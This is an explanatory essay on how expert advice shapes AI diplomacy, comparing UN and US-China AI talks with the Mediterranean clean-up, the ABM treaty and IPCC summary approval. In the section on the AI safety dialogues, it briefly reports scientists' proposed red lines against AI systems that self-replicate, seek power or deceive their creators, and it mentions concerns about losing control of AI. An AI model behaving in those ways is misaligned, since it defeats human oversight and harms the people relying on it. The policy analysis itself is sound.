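# How technical expertise should feed into intergovernmental AI negotiations

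## What negotiators need from experts, and how influence is judged

Governments negotiating over a technical subject usually need help from people who understand it better than diplomats do. Some scientists, engineers and other specialists write assessments, which are structured judgements of what existing research shows. Others answer delegations' questions, join the delegations themselves, or publish warnings from outside the negotiations. Negotiations over the climate, the ozone layer, nuclear testing and food safety have each developed their own arrangement for using experts over decades. Negotiations over artificial intelligence (AI) are only a few years old, and governments still disagree about who should choose the experts and how much say states should have over what they write.

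Few governments can examine the most capable AI systems for themselves. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them, and foreign ministries elsewhere have to rely on others' accounts of what the systems can do.

The talks take place in four main settings. At the United Nations, a panel of 40 experts that the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 reports each year to the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting of states on AI governance. In Geneva, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discuss autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi, produce non-binding declarations.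 The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. Their presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and should next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Four things negotiators ask for

Negotiators' most basic request is for a common account of the facts. Two states that disagree about what current AI systems can do will struggle to agree on a rule for them. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call shared scientific understanding a necessary precondition for states' progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though they grant that it does not guarantee cooperation. "Necessary" is probably too strong. All three fields had a scientific body, so the examples don't show whether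 states would have made progress without one.

Negotiators also want to know how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Specialists call estimating this risk assessment, and they distinguish it from risk management, which is deciding what to do about the risk. An engineer can estimate that a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, but a government has to decide whether its citizens should live with that risk. Such estimates are uncertain for AI. Pouget and colleagues single out the likelihood of future scenarios as a topic on which political interests can easily dilute findings, presumably because scientists have little data with which to defend them.

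Negotiators next need options, with the drawbacks of each. Suppose two governments are considering a rule that developers must test models before release. Something close to this is already under discussion. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Washington expected to exchange best practices for such testing with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Experts could set out what present tests detect and miss, how long they take, who is competent to run them, and what a developer loses by waiting. By convention they would not recommend a choice. Most assessment bodies aim to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, because scientists who recommend a choice become a party to the dispute and lose some of their standing as scientists. The line is blurrier than the convention suggests, since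 somebody has to pick which options to assess, and an option that nobody has assessed rarely survives a negotiation.

Finally, negotiators ask experts for ways to check that the parties keep an agreement, which diplomats call verification. The Shenzhen meeting produced a promise without it. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work. Checking it looks hard. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground nuclear explosion, but an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after ten minutes' thought leaves the same outward trace as one who approves it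 in a second. Experts would have to work out which records could show the difference, and whether a rival would ever let anyone see them.

These requests call for different people. A university scientist who knows the literature can supply the common account of facts, while verification needs engineers who have access to equipment and often a security clearance. A body that does one of these jobs well may be unsuited to another, so it would be unfair to judge a panel of literature reviewers by whether it produced an inspection scheme.

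### Agenda control, consensus and policy uptake

Experts can influence a negotiation in at least three ways, and a body that scores well on one may do nothing on the others.

Agenda control is the power to decide which questions experts answer and which issues negotiators discuss. Experts have some of it when delegations take up a problem that experts raised, and governments have it when they write the questions. Small choices of framing can shift it. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's state news agency described an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The difference is partly vocabulary, since "superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred word for the technology.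 The setting may matter more. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson placed the first session inside the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), and talks that start there will tend to bring in the specialists trade officials know.

The early work on the International AI Safety Report, the assessment that governments launched at Bletchley under Yoshua Bengio, also led to a dispute over scope. Its 2024 interim edition covered the risks of advanced AI but not the benefits. Pouget and colleagues note that the Irish member of its advisory panel filed a short dissent calling the general tone "excessively negative". Someone had decided that the report should cover what could go wrong, and a more careful account of the risks would not have satisfied a government that wanted a different question answered.

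The word "consensus" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Scientific consensus is broad agreement among experts about what the evidence shows. Diplomatic consensus is the adoption of a text without a formal objection from any state, which gives every state a veto. One delegation can therefore keep the word "negotiate" out of a final text even when scientists broadly agree that a danger is real.

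*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at the UN arms conference in Geneva in November, Russia refused the word "negotiate" in the final report, so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no settled content or legal status. The United States also opposed a treaty mandate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). New law had broad support, but that was not enough under the consensus rule. Whether experts helped to bring consensus therefore depends on whether their work moved states towards a text that all of them could accept. Agreement among the experts may help, but states can also agree on a text while the science is in dispute, by choosing words vague enough for everyone.

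Policy uptake is the traceable use of expert findings in a treaty, a decision, a standard or a national position. A preamble that welcomes a scientific report is weak evidence of influence, because governments can welcome a report without committing to act on it. A clause whose numerical limit comes directly from the experts' calculations is much stronger evidence. Governments often commission an assessment when they already lean towards acting, so a treaty that follows might have been agreed anyway. Better evidence comes from comparing drafts written before and after the experts reported, from negotiators' own records, and from cases where a government changed a position it had reason to keep. Political scientists have tried to measure such effects across many cases, with mixed success.

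In the early 1990s, the political scientist Peter Haas developed an influential account of how governments take up expertise, based on the idea of an epistemic community. This is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests for whether a claim is valid, and a policy aim. In his account, governments turn to such people when they are unsure of their own interests, some of the experts end up inside ministries and delegations, and the network's view becomes the state's view. All four conditions matter. Members of an academic discipline share tests of validity but may want opposite policies, and campaigners may share values and an aim without any recognised expertise. AI researchers as a whole do not obviously qualify, because they share methods but disagree about how dangerous advanced systems are and what governments should do. Any epistemic community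 in AI is therefore likely to be a subset of the field, with rivals.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Governments accept some assessments and shelve others of similar quality. The usual starting point for explaining why is *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, a 2003 article by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues that compared attempts to apply research to environmental and development problems. It found that users judge such work on three qualities. Credibility is whether the evidence and arguments look scientifically sound. Salience is whether the work bears on the decision users have to make, when they have to make it. Legitimacy is whether the process looks fair, unbiased and respectful of the values and interests of everyone it affects.

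Audiences differ in how they judge salience, credibility and legitimacy. A report that seems legitimate in London may look like a rich countries' project in Nairobi. Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to raise one of the three usually weaken the others somewhat.

The clearest dilemma is how much to involve governments. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments trust institutions that respond to their priorities and represent different national circumstances. But he also writes that scientific credibility depends on independence from governments, including the freedom to publish findings they dislike. Too much involvement compromises the science, while complete isolation produces findings of no use to policymakers. Pouget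 and colleagues add that officials who help draft a report are more likely to accept it, but they delay it and may weaken it. Critics have accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments approve its summaries, of understating climate impacts to reach political compromise.

The size of the trade-off depends on how the process is designed. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, governments help define the questions and approve the summaries, while experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence. Government involvement at the start and end adds legitimacy, and leaving the assessment to experts is meant to protect credibility. This arrangement may even add credibility with some audiences, since a government that distrusts foreign scientists has more reason to believe a report its own nominees helped write.

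Salience also involves trade-offs, in both timing and scope. An annual assessment suits a fast-moving negotiation better than one that takes six or seven years, as the IPCC's do, but the longer cycle allows several rounds of review. A report confined to the risks of the most advanced systems is useful to states worried about those risks, but governments that fear missing out on AI's economic benefits may see it as a judgement that their concerns come second. A wider scope would win some of them over, but it would also give everyone more to disagree about.

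### What is peculiar to AI

These tensions exist in every field, but AI makes several of them worse. Pouget and colleagues conclude that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more closely tied to national strategy.

The basic physics in a climate assessment changes little from one cycle to the next, whereas what AI researchers agree on keeps shifting as developers release new systems and people find new uses for them. Researchers publish much of the important work without peer review because review takes too long, and the Safety Report openly used such sources. A body that accepts only peer-reviewed work will describe systems that are already out of date, but one that accepts other work needs staff and money to vet it and gives any government that dislikes the findings an easy objection.

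Outsiders also lack data, and the people with the best evidence are often those a rule would bind. Nobody systematically collects and publishes information on what current systems can do or how people use them, and AI companies guard much of it for commercial reasons. An assessment body can ask companies for this information, but competition, legal worries and conflicts of interest will affect what they hand over. The Safety Report's interim edition had no channel for confidential or classified material. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that industry funds much of AI research, which favours commercial applications over the study of effects on society.

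States also disagree about which risks deserve attention, and their positions change. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues could imagine the United States complaining if other countries diluted the discussion of risk. In November 2026, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" apart from "some bad elements", as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). A scientific body that tailors its questions to one administration's concerns may find that the next administration has different ones.

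Finally, the United States and China hold most of the AI capability. They can consult their own experts and laboratories, so they need an international panel less than other states do, and an agreement without them would leave out most of the systems it was meant to cover. They also have reasons to distrust each other's evidence. Ng reports that AI chips and export controls remained in dispute despite the warm words in Shenzhen. Neither government has refused to talk, and in September Trump agreed with Xi on a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents. But at the November summit, Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI.

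## Networks of scientists outside the talks: the Mediterranean, missile defence and AI red lines

Scientists can influence a negotiation without taking part in it. They can agree with colleagues from the other side on what the danger is and what to do about it, then try to persuade their own governments. If they succeed, the delegations start with positions that are already closer together. Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities, the networks of like-minded experts described above, is largely about this process, and his main evidence is the clean-up of the Mediterranean. Emanuel Adler, his co-author, gave a similar account of the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Since 2023 a group of Chinese and Western AI scientists has been trying to influence governments in a similar way.

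### Marine scientists around the Mediterranean

In the early 1970s most cities on the Mediterranean pumped their sewage into it untreated, and tankers rinsed their tanks at sea. The countries around it were unlikely to clean it up together. Israel and several of its Arab neighbours fought a war in 1973, and Greece and Turkey nearly fought one over Cyprus the next year. Poorer governments suspected that rich ones wanted pollution rules in order to hold back poorer countries' industry. Algeria's president, Houari Boumédiène, said that if improving the environment meant less bread for Algerians, he was against it.

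Nearly all the coastal states nevertheless adopted a joint programme, the Mediterranean Action Plan, in 1975, and a framework treaty in Barcelona the following year. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), then a small new agency, had brought them together. At first, many governments were thinking mainly of oil from ships. By 1980 they were agreeing to limits on pollution from their own factories and drains, and Haas wanted to explain the change.

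His explanation, in *Do regimes matter?* (1989), begins with the marine scientists and ecologists at UNEP, in other UN agencies and in national laboratories. Stjepan Keckes, a Yugoslav marine scientist, ran UNEP's regional seas programme. These scientists saw the sea as a single system that took in pollution from rivers and the air as well as from ships, so they thought a treaty about tankers was far too narrow.

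UNEP then paid for a joint monitoring programme and gave laboratories in the poorer countries instruments and training. Governments could regard the data as their own because their scientists had collected it. The work also raised those scientists' standing at home. When governments set up environment agencies or had to send someone to the technical meetings, they turned to people from the programme, because few others were qualified. Haas argues that the plan itself put these experts in a position to steer their governments towards aims the governments had not had when they joined it. From their new posts, the experts pressed for wider international rules and matching domestic laws. Their colleagues in other capitals did the same, so national policies converged.

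The monitoring showed that most of the pollution came from land, much of it carried by rivers. In Athens in 1980 the parties signed a protocol on these land-based sources, with two lists of substances. States agreed to eliminate pollution by substances on the stricter list, which includes mercury, cadmium, persistent plastics, used lubricating oils, radioactive substances and organohalogens such as DDT and PCBs. The milder list includes zinc, copper, lead, crude oil, some detergents and the microbes in sewage. States only had to limit pollution by these strictly, through permits that each government would issue itself. Treaties for the north-east Atlantic already used lists of this kind, so the scientists did not have to invent the format.

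Haas also compared the coastal states. Governments adopted stronger pollution controls and supported the plan more actively when members of the network ran or advised the responsible agencies than when the network had little presence. Egypt and Algeria are the most important cases, because neither was rich and Algeria was hostile at first.

### How an American idea reached Moscow

In the nuclear case, the network first formed inside one country. In the late 1950s, economists, physicists and strategists at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and MIT, among them Thomas Schelling and Jerome Wiesner, worked out why a defence against missiles might be dangerous. Suppose two rivals each hold back from attacking because the other could still strike back. If one builds a shield good enough to stop a weakened counter-strike, the other can no longer count on retaliation, so it builds more missiles to get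 through the shield. In a crisis, both now have more reason to fire first. The country with the shield might stop whatever missiles survived its attack, and the other fears being attacked for that reason. On this reasoning, two rivals are safer if neither defends itself against missiles.

This idea is not obvious to most people, and it was not obvious to Soviet officials. Adler (1992) describes how it spread in three stages. It first took hold within the American group. Members then brought it into government, where Wiesner became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961 and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, came to accept the argument. Finally, it reached the Soviet Union through private meetings, above all the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs had been talking since 1957. American physicists made the case against missile defence to their Soviet counterparts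 at Pugwash in 1964. Several of the Soviet participants were senior members of the Academy of Sciences with access to the leadership.

The Soviet leadership took some time to change its position. McNamara made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Kosygin indignantly rejected it, saying that defences save lives and offensive weapons take them. A year later Moscow agreed to discuss both kinds of weapon. By 1970 its negotiators were pressing for a treaty on defences alone, and in May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with no more than 100 interceptors per site.

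### The bargaining objection

Some doubt that the experts deserve the credit. In *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* (1992), the negotiation scholar James Sebenius complained that studies tend to treat cooperation as something states either do or don't do, which draws attention away from who gains most from a deal and how much better it could have been for everyone. Expert networks look less impressive once those questions are considered. Governments bargain over gains and losses, and a network may seem powerful only because it recommended what the strongest states were about to accept. Scholars also have little reason to write about networks whose advice nobody took.

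Haas's *Introduction* to the same 1992 journal issue contains an answer. He wrote that the networks explain cause and effect, help states identify their interests and pick out salient points for negotiation. If experts helped to form the interests, showing that governments then bargained over them does not refute his argument. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, the Spanish translation of their conclusion to that issue, also granted that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices the networks helped to create.

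Both sides agree that power matters, but they disagree about when governments came to want the outcome. The evidence supports Sebenius's side if a government already wanted it before hearing from the experts, and Haas's if the government changed its mind afterwards for the experts' reasons.

The Mediterranean evidence is better than most because it compares states. All of them had the same treaty and the same offer of help from UNEP, yet their behaviour varied with the strength of the network in each. This could be because a government already inclined to clean up its coast is also likely to appoint marine scientists. Algeria is the best evidence against that explanation, since its government plainly was not so inclined. But Boumédiène died in December 1978, and a new president might have softened the policy anyway. Poorer states also received equipment and training for taking part, and several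 states had tourist beaches to protect. The protocol's two lists look like a bargain too, in which every state would eliminate the worst poisons while those still industrialising kept control of their own permits for the rest. Most likely, the scientists widened what the protocol covered and bargaining determined how strict it would be.

The ABM case is harder to credit to the network. After years of private discussion, Soviet policy did shift towards the position the American group had been advocating, but the defensive system around Moscow was also not working well. In September 1967 the Johnson administration announced a missile defence of its own, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to want limits on a technology in which the United States was probably ahead. In the United States, protests against missile sites near big cities and a tied Senate vote in 1969 made a large system look politically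 doubtful. A Soviet leader who did not believe Schelling's theory could still have signed. Pugwash probably made the Soviet proposals come sooner and go further, because somebody in Moscow had to be able to make sense of an offer to leave both countries undefended. It is much harder to show that Pugwash was necessary for the treaty.

### AI scientists draw red lines

The AI scientists opened their 2024 Beijing statement by recalling the Cold War, when, in their view, scientific and governmental cooperation helped avert a nuclear catastrophe. The statement came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began at Ditchley Park near Oxford in 2023, moved to Beijing and Venice in 2024, and reached Shanghai in July 2025. The participants are few and eminent. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page kept by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Andrew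 Yao of Tsinghua University as a signatory at Ditchley, Beijing and Venice, and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto at Beijing and Venice. Both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as has Yoshua Bengio, another regular participant.

Their demands grew more specific with each meeting. At Ditchley they wanted governments to make developers register the most capable models and submit to outside audits, and asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing they set red lines for what nobody should build. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists among these systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators.

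The Venice statement focused on enforcement, under which developers would have to show their own government that a system would not cross the red lines. According to AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, the signatories also asked states to encourage AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and support independent research on verification. Noema's text adds incident reporting and, as a penalty, would let a country make access to its market conditional on compliance with global standards. A year later, the Shanghai statement again called for red lines, and for research on systems that are safe by design.

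The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is the least demanding of these texts. About a hundred researchers, including Chinese and Americans, drew it up at a conference in April 2025 with the Singapore government's support. They agreed on the need to study how to assess the risks of AI systems, build trustworthy ones and keep control of them after release. They reasoned that even competitors gain from sharing some of this work. The priorities include research on thresholds of unacceptable risk, which any treaty with red lines would need.

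The Global Call for AI Red Lines sought a broad range of signatories. Its organisers, led by The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety, launched it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have since signed. They include Hinton, Bengio and Yao, 11 former heads of state and ministers, a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, and staff of the companies that a treaty would bind, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. According to the launch release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the campaign had expanded beyond the AI scientific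 community.

That expansion reduced agreement. The dialogue participants come close to Haas's definition of an epistemic community, since they share an account of how AI could escape human control and a policy that follows from it. The Global Call's supporters share much less. Its organisers offer examples of red lines, such as AI in nuclear command and systems that impersonate people, but endorse no particular one and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. A delegation that wanted to act on the call would still have to decide what to prohibit.

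### Traces in official texts

#### China

Chinese official texts contain the closest matches. In September 2024, six months after the Beijing statement, a Chinese national standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework that warns of future systems replicating themselves, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. Two of the Beijing red lines appear in it almost word for word. But the framework does not credit the scientists, and its drafters could have found the ideas elsewhere, because Western researchers had been writing about self-replication and power-seeking for years.

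There is better evidence that experts helped create an institution. In February 2025 Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it a significant victory for a group of Chinese policy entrepreneurs who had long warned about catastrophic risks. They also saw it as a sign that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. This is close to the mechanism Haas described in the Mediterranean, in which well-placed experts secure an official institution to work on an idea that has spread between countries. But the timing does not show that the Venice signatories brought the association about. Britain and the United States had announced their institutes in November 2023, and Beijing had a diplomatic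 reason to want a body that could meet them. The Carnegie analysts also doubted how much influence the association would have in China, where policy puts development first.

Some of the scientists do have access to people in power. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports that Hinton discussed the subject privately with Chinese officials at the time of the Shanghai dialogue. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned publicly at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that self-improving systems could escape human control. It is not public whether he had told the Politburo the same thing.

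A year later, at the 2026 conference, Xi Jinping spoke about losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments from specialists on Chinese technology policy, says this is the first time Xi is known to have mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI. One contributor suggests that the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" may be a sign that Xi worries about flaws in the models themselves. It is unclear whether he means the same thing by losing control as the dialogue participants do. An essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal seemed to use human control in a wider sense that included preserving human judgement and power in general.

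Earlier Chinese statements make it harder to credit the dialogues. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, includes an official call to ensure that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments". China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, was already talking in those terms at the Security Council in July 2023, three months before the scientists met at Ditchley. The dialogues can at most have sharpened a concern that Chinese diplomats had already voiced.

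#### The United States

US policy has mostly moved away from what the scientists asked for. The Ditchley signatories wanted compulsory registration. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI that lets developers choose to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The government now has a process for designating the most capable models, which is part of what a registration scheme would need, but the order's purposes are innovation and national security.

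Two joint steps with China resemble the scientists' proposals. The Venice signatories wanted incident reporting, which is the purpose of the direct channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September. The resemblance is the only evidence of a link. Rival nuclear powers have kept hotlines since 1963, so officials who wanted one for AI already had a model.

On nuclear weapons, it was the scientists who borrowed from governments. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, and the Global Call's organisers cite this as a principle the two countries have already accepted. The United States had written a similar rule into its nuclear policy in 2022, before the dialogues existed. Citing governments' own commitments is a sensible tactic, since it's easier to extend a commitment than to create one.

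#### The United Nations

Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, two of the best-known signatories of the Global Call, now co-chair the UN Panel, the most visible scientific role in the field. In the Mediterranean case, scientists used such positions to press for stronger rules, but the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations in the panel's first report, in July 2026, because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

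They report to governments that have other priorities. Before the first Global Dialogue that month, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. Safe AI and human oversight both appear in the four agenda themes that Tanner and colleagues list, but a treaty on prohibitions does not.

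#### Who would pay for a red line

Sebenius's question about who gains has no agreed answer for AI red lines. According to the UN Panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If governments agreed to stop building systems that can improve themselves, American companies might lose the most valuable product of their lead, and China might lose its chance to close the gap. Either government could believe that the other had gained more, even if both accepted the scientists' account of the danger. The ABM Treaty avoided this problem because each side gave up roughly the same thing and satellites could count the launchers. AI scientists have not yet offered negotiators an equivalent, and the Venice signatories' request for research on verification was partly an admission of that.

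The Global Call's signatories asked governments to reach an agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026. By early December governments had not reached one, and the closest they had come was the Shenzhen promise on AI in military decisions.

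## The climate panel (IPCC): assessments that governments commission and approve

The marine scientists at UNEP and the AI scientists at Ditchley had to win governments over from outside, but climate scientists work through a body whose members are states. UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization set up the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 members. Governments help set the questions, approve the summaries and pay for the work, though the scientists who write the reports are unpaid. People who call for an "IPCC for AI" usually have some version of this arrangement in mind.

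### One assessment cycle

At the start of each cycle, governments elect a Bureau of some thirty scientists to run the work. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit emissions (mitigation). Each group writes a report of up to 3,000 pages and a Summary for Policymakers of a few dozen pages. A shorter Synthesis Report then draws on all three reports.

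Governments first influence a report's content through its outline. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), a meeting of experts drafts the outline, and the member governments then decide whether to commission the report and settle its scope, schedule and budget. The outline is only a list of chapter titles and bullet points, but delegates fight over it because authors will struggle to give much space to a subject it omits. In *Governmental Approval*, a book chapter that draws on years of watching IPCC sessions, De Pryck notes that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the words "fossil fuel" at this stage.

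Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors, but the Bureau members of each working group choose them and can add people known for their publications. They have to aim for a range of scientific views, a spread of regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of IPCC veterans and newcomers. A government that wants a friendly author can do little more than nominate one, although it did help to elect the Bureau members.

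The authors then work on their own for several years. They send a first draft to other experts and a revised draft to both experts and governments, and each review normally lasts eight weeks. They must answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers once the report is final. They must also describe well-supported views they don't share and grade their findings on fixed scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high, and likelihood, where they can quantify it, runs from exceptionally unlikely to virtually certain.

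The sixth assessment ran from October 2015 to March 2023, nearly seven and a half years. These are the IPCC's own counts for its three main reports:

| Report | Published | Authors | Papers cited | Review comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical science | August 2021 | 234 | over 14,000 | 78,007 |
| Impacts and adaptation | February 2022 | 270 | over 34,000 | 62,418 |
| Mitigation | April 2022 | 278 | over 18,000 | 59,212 |

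That makes 782 authors, some 66,000 papers and almost 200,000 comments.

### Line by line

Governments accept the full report without debating its text, but they approve its summary line by line, in a session that usually lasts a week.

The authors sit on a podium facing the delegations. When a delegate objects to a sentence, the authors explain it and may offer other wording. If that fails, the chair sends those who disagree to the back of the room for a "huddle", or to a formal contact group led by two government delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it.

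The rule that the summary must be consistent with the full report protects authors by letting them refuse wording that the evidence doesn't support. In the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, who co-chaired the working group on impacts, compared the process to a pair of valves, with scientists able to move findings into or out of the summary and governments able only to move them out. De Pryck adds that the IPCC could not change a statement against its authors' will without attracting severe criticism, though the chairs press authors hard to compromise. Authors can also threaten to resign. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the fifth assessment, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from its Synthesis Report. They became more cooperative when the authors said they would resign, and the two sides agreed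 the next day.

Summaries mostly grow in governments' hands, although Field's comparison might suggest that they shrink. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments and found that the text grew by between 17% and 53%. They also classified all 886 changes to one of the eight, the 2014 summary on impacts. The summary's authors had made 598 of these before the session, in response to written comments, mostly for clarity, rigour or explanation. The changes made in the session had more to do with policy relevance, added examples and emphasis. Field was one of the study's authors, so the team was partly judging its own work when it assigned purposes to the changes, but the word counts are easy to check. They also show which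 passages shrank, and these were ones where a government had something to lose in the climate negotiations.

### The 2010 review and conflicts of interest

The IPCC adopted some of these rules after an embarrassing error. Its 2007 report on impacts included a claim, taken from a campaign group's report, that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The IPCC's leaders at first dismissed the criticism. In 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked.

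The reviewers reported that August, and the governments spent nearly two years acting on their advice. *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2014), part of a continuing record of environmental talks kept by observers, describes the steps. In October 2010 the governments adopted decisions on the use of sources outside peer-reviewed journals, on how authors express uncertainty, and on a process for correcting errors. In May 2011 they created an Executive Committee to run the IPCC's work between sessions. The reviewers had wanted outsiders on it, but the IPCC filled it with its own officers and gave its senior staff advisory seats. The reviewers also asked that governments submit written comments before an approval session, and the procedures now provide for this.

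The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy before the review. It adopted one in May 2011 and agreed the disclosure form and detailed procedures that November. Bureau members, authors, review editors and technical staff declare their relevant professional, financial and other interests before they are appointed, and report any later changes. A conflict is an interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Strong opinions don't count as conflicts, and the people choosing authors are supposed to balance them within the team. A committee of the IPCC's elected leaders and two legal experts from its parent organisations checks Bureau members' forms, and each working group's Bureau checks its authors' forms. Someone with a conflict has to resolve it or stand aside. The IPCC can make an exception for someone whose contribution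 nobody else could provide, but it has to disclose the exception publicly.

The policy doesn't cover the government delegates who approve the summaries.

### Berlin, April 2014

Delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the summary of the fifth assessment's mitigation report. The draft had drawn more than 38,000 comments. Governments were due to conclude a new climate agreement in Paris at the end of 2015.

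The worst fight was over figures that showed how emissions had changed in each of the World Bank's four income groups of countries. According to RealClimate (2014), a blog run by climate scientists, some governments disliked the figures because they showed that emissions had risen over the previous decade in upper-middle-income countries, which include China and Brazil, but had stagnated in rich countries. In the climate talks, the main duties to cut emissions still fell on a list of developed countries from 1992, and the figures were an argument for changing that.

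A contact group argued over the income groups for three days. The authors said that income predicted emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed, that researchers commonly used it, and that four groups were enough to separate unlike countries. Opponents replied that the World Bank's categories had no bearing on climate change, that a country's income at one moment ignored its history, and that negotiators would use the figures directly in the talks on the new agreement. Some proposed a simple division into developed and developing countries. The authors answered that this would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low. On the last day they offered to keep the groups but remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote, and several countries rejected that too.

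On Friday evening the co-chairs gave up, and the contact group met again to delete three figures and part of a fourth. One of these sorted countries by region, not income. The related paragraphs were removed too, because the authors thought phrases like "some other countries" were uninformative. Other delegations then asked to keep references to the chapters containing the deleted material, but China, India, Saudi Arabia and others got most of those removed as well. Saudi Arabia also filed a formal reservation about income-based groupings, which nine more countries joined, according to Inter Press Service's *IPCC Climate Report Calls for "Major Institutional Change"* (2014).

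The section on international cooperation was cut heavily the same night. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had jointly led the chapter behind it, gives a first-hand account in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). A contact group started on the section at about 11pm, with two hours to find acceptable text. It deleted whatever made any one government uncomfortable, which Stavins estimates was almost three-quarters of the section. Mach and colleagues, who compared matching paragraphs, found a cut of 66%, from 677 words to 233.

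Stavins blamed the structure of the process rather than the delegates. Many delegates were also their countries' climate negotiators, and the IPCC had asked them to approve a critical review of agreements they had negotiated. Stavins called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". The three co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014) that the authors had also agreed to the final text, and that it represented "the current consensus between governments". That fairly describes the diplomatic consensus, but the scientific consensus was in the longer draft.

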